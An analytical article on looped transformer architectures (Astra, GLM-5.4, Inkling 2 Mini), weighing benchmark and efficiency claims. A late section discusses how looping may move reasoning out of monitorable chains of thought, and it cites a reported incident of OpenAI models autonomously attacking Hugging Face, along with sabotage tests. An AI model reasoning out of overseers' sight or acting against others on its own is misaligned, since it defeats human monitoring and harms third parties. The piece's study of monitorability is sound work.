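Astra's most striking result is on ARC-AGI-3, which replaces the coloured grids of the earlier ARC-AGI tests with small interactive games whose rules the player has to discover. Raschka reports that Astra scored 99.9%, compared with 7.8% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Readers may be inclined to credit recurrence for this score because small recurrent networks had done surprisingly well on the first two ARC-AGI tests.

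But the two models differ in more than their layers. Raschka found Astra especially good at operating software through its graphical interface, and links this to reports that OpenAI bought tens of thousands of Mac computers for reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. A model with that much training on screens might well do better at unfamiliar games, with or without a loop. On a broader index of many tasks, Astra was ahead of other models, but not by a large margin. This uneven improvement could equally come from a loop that helps with certain kinds of problem or from training aimed at those problems.

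The harness, which is the software that passes a task to the model and carries out its actions, can also affect a model's results. Raschka notes that developers usually train a model with one main harness in mind, often one that suits the model's strengths. Any comparison of two models on interactive games therefore has to use a harness that suits both.

OpenAI would need an ablation to show that the loop contributes to Astra's score. It could train two smaller versions of Astra on the same data, one with the loop and one with separate layers of the same effective depth, and give both the same later training and harness. Using smaller versions would also make a difference easier to see, because a model that scores 99.9% has almost no room to improve.

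People have also tried to infer a model's architecture from its score. In May, *The Looped Transformer Moment* (Wang, 2026) discussed rumours that Anthropic's Claude Mythos was looped. Mythos had scored 80% on the longest version of GraphWalks BFS, which tests search through a graph described in the prompt, while Claude Opus 4.6 had scored 38.7%. Wang called the idea speculation but found the higher score consistent with it.

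Looping plausibly helps on GraphWalks, since Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026) reports that extra passes improve one looped model's scores. But a larger model or more training on long documents might also raise scores, so a high score could come from a looped model or from a much better unlooped one.

### GLM-5.4 and the claim of 2 to 3 trillion parameters

In the announcement that Willison (2026) quotes in *GLM-5.4*, Z.ai describes the loop as a way to get "a deeper network without increasing the parameter count". The company added the loop to its finished GLM-5 base model by continuing training with layers 27 to 54 running twice. Maier reports that it waited until then because looped models trained from scratch have tended to fall behind ordinary ones on the same training budget. Schwethelm and colleagues found the same for dense models, and McLeish and colleagues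 had already shown that a loop can be added to a finished model.

In the converted model, letting the second pass overwrite the state made the numbers in it grow from pass to pass, so later layers received inputs unlike any they had trained on. Z.ai therefore added a gate that sets how much of the update to keep for each token and each pass. After training, the gate kept only part of the first pass's update but all of the second's. The first pass also changed the state more on harder tokens. Z.ai describes this as a division of labour, which may be right, but the gate's values show only how much of the state changed, not what each pass computed.

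The other difficulty was memory, because a simple loop needs a second key-value cache for its second pass. In GLM-5.4, the second pass reuses the entries that the first pass selected and adds its own short window of 128 tokens. For a model that accepts prompts of up to a million tokens, this removes most of the extra memory that a simple loop would need.

Z.ai says that GLM-5.4, with 750 billion parameters, is as intelligent as models with 2 to 3 trillion. *Z.ai lance le modèle IA chinois GLM-5.4*, a report on the French site Developpez.com, attributes this to the looped architecture. A rough calculation shows how much the loop could contribute. If the 78 layers are equal in size and hold all the parameters, the 28 repeated ones hold about 269 billion. Suppose the second pass were worth as much as 28 entirely new layers. The model would then match an unlooped one with

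750 + 269 ≈ 1,020 billion parameters

With the recurrence-equivalence exponent of 0.46, the figure is only about 850 billion. That exponent is a rough guide here because it comes from much smaller dense models that looped throughout training. But even the generous figure is about half the lower end of Z.ai's claim. If GLM-5.4 does match models with 2 trillion parameters, most of the gain must come from something other than extra depth, such as better data, or the claim refers mainly to tasks where stored knowledge matters little.

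### The 30-billion-parameter ablation

Z.ai's best evidence comes from a smaller model with the same architecture as the GLM-5.4 base. The company compared versions with and without the loop, both with 30 billion parameters and both allowed to reason in writing before they answered. Maier gives the scores in per cent:

| Benchmark | Without the loop | With the loop | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
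| AIME25 (competition mathematics) | 19.17 | 30.42 | 11.25 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 47.58 | 56.26 | 8.68 |
| AA-LCR (reasoning over long documents) | 40.33 | 47.67 | 7.34 |
| MMLU-Pro (questions from many subjects) | 71.65 | 75.05 | 3.40 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 50.20 | 53.47 | 3.27 |

Comparing the two versions is much more informative than comparing GLM-5.4 with another company's model, because they share a developer, a design and a parameter count. They are also larger than the models in most published experiments on looping. The looped version scored higher on all five benchmarks. Its lead was biggest in mathematics and smaller on MMLU-Pro, which depends more on recall. We would expect this pattern if looping helps a model use its knowledge more than it helps the model store it.

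The mathematics result is less precise than it looks, because AIME25 has only 30 problems and the gain amounts to about 3.4 extra problems solved. Both scores are consistent with averaging over eight attempts at each problem. Averaging reduces the effect of luck on any one answer, but it doesn't make up for the small number of problems or show how much a second training run would have differed. Maier adds that the starting score of 19% is low, so a large relative gain at this size is weak evidence about the flagship.

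The two versions also differ in training computation, with the looped version using about 10% more in total. An extra 10% of ordinary training would probably not raise a mathematics score by more than half, but a small amount of well-chosen text late in training can have a large effect on benchmark scores. So it matters whether the extra computation went into running the second pass on the same text or into training on more text.

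The mismatch is bigger when the models answer questions. If the small model repeats the same share of its layers as the flagship, each token passes through 106/78, or 1.36, times as many layers as in the unlooped one. The looped version wrote between 2% and about 15% fewer tokens, so it would still use roughly 16% to 33% more layer computation per answer. An unlooped model that used the same amount of computation to reason for longer might close some of the gap.

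Z.ai could settle most of this with two more controls. One is an unlooped model that gets the same additional training and is allowed to write for longer. The other is a model whose 28 middle layers are copied, with the copies then trained separately. The second is especially important because Kapl and colleagues found in their experiments that growing a model by copying its middle layers improved reasoning more than looping did.

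Z.ai says that it validated the loop at 1, 4, 30 and 750 billion parameters but has published numbers only for the 30-billion model. With results for all four sizes, readers could see whether the benefit grows or shrinks as models get larger.

### Evidence about the flagship itself

The launch announcement for GLM-5.4 had no benchmark table. According to Z.ai's developer documentation, the model beat its predecessor, GLM-5.3, in 51.1% of comparisons, tied in 25.7% and lost in 23.1%. The documentation doesn't give the tasks, the number of comparisons or the method of judging. GLM-5.4 also gained the ability to process images, so the loop isn't the only difference between the two models. In an informal test, Willison asked both to draw a pelican riding a bicycle and found the drawings similar in quality.

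The flagship can also be slow. Z.ai acknowledges that the model tends toward "marathon thinking", long stretches of reflection and self-correction that improve accuracy but take longer and cost more. Maier cites early coding tests in which GLM-5.4, at its maximum reasoning effort, took about four times as long as a competing model. The shorter answers in the 30-billion ablation evidently don't carry over to every setting.

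Outsiders may soon know more about the model. Z.ai had not released the weights by the end of November, but ModelIndex.ai's *GLM 5.4 API Pricing & Speed* (2026) lists them as open from 2 December. Researchers with the weights can decode the state after each pass and measure the gates. However, switching off the second pass would not fairly test the loop, for the same reason that stopping Ouro after one pass did not.

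### Inkling 2 Mini and its variable-loop sister

Inkling 2 Mini is a mixture-of-experts model that runs some of its layers more than once. It has 26.4 billion parameters and uses 3.4 billion of them for each token, or 5.4 billion if the repeated layers are counted each time they run. Thinking Machines Lab reports that it beats every open-weights model with fewer than 100 billion parameters on benchmarks such as DeepSWE, a set of software tasks, where it solved 48.2%. The company notes that evaluation setups vary by model. These rankings are useful for choosing a model, but they can't show how much repeating layers helps, because the other models also differ in data, size and design.

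The evidence about looping comes from a second model that the company released at the same time, which can run with different numbers of passes. The main measurement is the model's time horizon, which is roughly how long a skilled person would need for the hardest tasks that the model completes about half the time. Without a chain of thought, the model's horizon rose from 16 seconds with one pass to 37 seconds with three. On a benchmark of serial reasoning, where each step depends on the one before, scores kept improving up to ten passes, twice as many as in training.

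The improvement at ten passes is notable because this kind of extrapolation had mostly appeared in small networks trained on a single task. The looped language model in *ARLoop* stopped improving at the number of repetitions it had trained with. But the Inkling result comes from only one benchmark, and its tasks are made of serial steps, where extra passes should help most.

More passes also improved results on two long-context tests, GraphWalks BFS and MRCR v2, but not on four tests of factual knowledge, two of which use images. Thinking Machines Lab concludes that looping does not let the weights store more facts. This agrees with Zhu and colleagues' experiment on imaginary biographies, and the same pattern now appears in a model trained for practical use.

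The experiment cleanly tests whether extra passes help this model. The weights are identical at every setting, so neither the data nor the training method can explain the differences. The test is also fairer than stopping Ouro after one pass, because the variable-loop model did not learn to rely on a fixed number of passes. But a model trained only for one pass might do better with one pass than this model does.

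Comparing three passes with one doesn't test whether recurrence is better than ordinary depth, because three passes take more computation. A model with the same effective depth but separate layers might also have reached 37 seconds or more. However, a stack of separate layers could not run for ten passes after training for five.

Other researchers can repeat these measurements more easily than they can check most claims about large models. Local Model Watch's *「TML-d24-varloop-research-GGUF」VLMモデル* (2026) describes a compressed version of the variable-loop model that runs on a computer with 24 gigabytes of graphics memory and discusses how its performance changes with the number of loops.

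### Fewer tokens than which model?

Thinking Machines Lab says that looping lets Inkling 2 Mini reach the right answer with fewer tokens, but outside measurements seem to contradict this. *Thinking Machines has released Inkling 2 Mini, an open weights looped transformer* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) compares it with Alibaba's Qwen3.8 27B, an unlooped model with the same score on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index. Inkling generated about 152,000 tokens per task, roughly 38% more than Qwen's 110,000 or so.

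Both statements can be true because they involve different comparisons. In the developer's experiment, the variable-loop model's chain of thought became shorter as the number of passes rose, so looping may well save tokens relative to the same model without a loop. But a looped model does not necessarily write less than its competitors, and this one does not.

Tokens are a poor measure of cost anyway when one model does more work per token. Artificial Analysis multiplies tokens by the parameters active for each token and finds that Inkling uses about 2.8 times less computation than Qwen. The published averages would give a larger saving:

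(27 × 110) / (5.4 × 152) ≈ 3.6

The official measure probably counts something besides the output, such as the prompt text. Inkling is much cheaper to run on either figure.

However, that saving comes from Inkling's experts, not the loop. Qwen3.8 27B is a dense model, whereas Inkling uses only 3.4 billion parameters per token because of its experts. The loop raises that count to 5.4 billion, which means about 60% more computation per token. To be worthwhile, it has to improve or shorten the answers enough to make up for the extra computation. Only a comparison with an Inkling trained without the loop could show whether it does. Lee and colleagues' comparison of four designs came with the same warning.

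Prices depend even less directly on the architecture, because they also reflect each company's pricing decisions. Inkling costs $0.59 per task on the index and Qwen costs $3.53, and both score 20. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna costs $0.15 and scores 28. Z.ai charges the same for GLM-5.4 as for the previous model, according to IT之家's *GLM-5.4 API 上线智谱开放平台，价格与上代模型一致* (2026), although each token now passes through more layers than it would without the loop.

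Kahn describes recurrent depth as a way to reduce the computing power needed for each prompt. Repeating layers by itself increases computation, so a looped model saves computation only if it is small enough, or generates little enough text, to offset the extra passes.

An independent experiment shows that such claims can weaken under better controls. In *Qwen 4 Is Looped!*, Titus (2026) added a loop to a finished version of Qwen 4 with 35 billion parameters. Alibaba did not build the loop into the model, as the title might suggest. Titus later updated the article after a controlled re-test with several random seeds. The looped version got 82.6% of answers right and the ordinary one 82.0%, which Titus calls a tie. On a set of 681 problems, the size of Titus's original scorecard, that difference would be about four problems.

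The re-test did confirm the token savings. On structured planning and bug fixing, the looped version matched the ordinary model's accuracy, between 97.5% and 98.8%, with half as many thinking tokens. It finished only about 9% faster overall, partly because the halving applied only to particular kinds of task, and the extra passes probably used up some of the time saved. Accuracy was already close to 100%, so these tasks could show that the loop saved tokens but hardly whether it improved the model's reasoning.

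### How much of the reasoning goes unwritten

Saving tokens this way may make models less safe. Developers monitor AI agents partly by reading their chains of thought, and a model that reasons more between tokens may write down less of what it is doing. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank in Washington, told Kahn that OpenAI's use of recurrent depth was "potentially reckless". Wildeford cited an incident in July 2026, when several OpenAI models attacked the company Hugging Face on their own. Reading the models' chains of thought was one of the only ways investigators could work out what had happened.

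Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote that if the reports were true, the company seemed to be violating "one of the few redlines that exists in the AI industry". Several other experts were less worried about Astra itself but feared that it would make looping normal and that other companies would take it further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning at all.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the company cares deeply about monitoring chains of thought and has worked to preserve it since its first reasoning models. He expects monitoring to become harder, but for reasons that don't depend on changes in architecture. Other OpenAI researchers said the company had limited the looping so that Astra's reasoning would stay legible.

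The two sides are partly arguing about different things, since a limited loop in one model may do little harm but still encourage longer loops in other models. Two other developers released looped models within three months, though either may have started work long before the news about Astra. Maier says Z.ai's next step is to let the model use more passes on harder tokens. The model would then do the most unwritten computation on the tokens where a monitor would most like to see the reasoning.

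Z.ai interprets the shorter answers in its ablation as a sign that reasoning has moved from visible tokens into the loop. It presents this shift, which critics fear, as an advantage. Maier finds the interpretation plausible but points out that the additional training could have shortened the answers in other ways. A model might also just repeat itself less. To test the interpretation, researchers could check whether the missing sentences contained steps that the answer depends on, and whether those steps can be decoded from the state between passes.

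The variable-loop model provides the most direct measurements so far:

| Measurement | Result as the number of passes rises |
|---|---|
| Time horizon without a chain of thought | Up from 16 to 37 seconds between one pass and three |
| Length of the chain of thought | Shorter |
| Legibility of the chain of thought | Stays legible |
| Tests of sabotage by the model acting as an agent | No upward trend |

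The first result supports the critics. With the same weights, two extra passes more than doubled the length of task the model could do without writing anything down. Tasks of the new length still take a human only 37 seconds, very little compared with the tasks people use agents for, so the model still has to write to do long tasks.

The other results are only partly reassuring. Legible text can leave out steps without a reader noticing. A model this small may be too weak to do much sabotage however many passes it runs, so the flat trend in sabotage might not hold in a model like Astra. Thinking Machines Lab deserves credit for measuring all this and for releasing the model so that others can check, but the results come from one small model whose developer has an interest in the outcome.

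Evidence from OpenAI supports part of Pachocki's answer. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026), Wang and colleagues found that a model's ability to reason without writing closely tracks improvements in pretraining, the long first phase of training in which it learns to predict text. If this holds, a company that avoided loops but kept improving its pretraining would still produce models that do more of their reasoning without writing it out.

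The architecture can still matter. Pretraining cannot explain the change from 16 to 37 seconds, because the weights stayed the same. A loop can also improve pretraining, in which case the two causes are hard to separate by comparing successive models. It is reasonable to conclude that unwritten reasoning grows with better pretraining and that extra passes can add to it. OpenAI could measure how much a limited loop adds in a frontier model by running the same tests on versions of Astra with and without the loop.

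### Questions to ask of an announcement

- Which layers repeat, how many times, and does the number vary? With these figures, a reader can work out the effective depth. Counting every repetition as a new layer also gives a generous estimate of the loop's worth, which is useful when a company compares its model with much larger ones.
- When did the loop enter training? If the developer added it to a finished model, the unlooped comparison should have received the same additional text.
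- Is the comparison with a predecessor, a competitor, or the same model without the loop? Only the last of these isolates the loop, and it is better still with a second control that has separate layers and the same effective depth.
- What did the developer hold equal? "Same size" leaves open the training FLOPs, the computation per answer and the memory for attention.
- If the model uses fewer tokens, fewer than which model, on which tasks, and at what accuracy? The number of tokens means little until someone multiplies it by the computation per token.
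- Who ran the tests, with which harness and how many training runs? If the developer tried several model sizes, it should report all of them.
- Does performance rise with the number of passes on tasks with many dependent steps, while recall of facts stays the same? Gains that are equally large everywhere suggest better data or more training.
- How much can the model do without a chain of thought at each number of passes, and does its written reasoning still include the steps that determine the answer?
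- Can outsiders change the number of passes themselves? If they can, they don't have to take the developer's word for the answers to the previous two questions.
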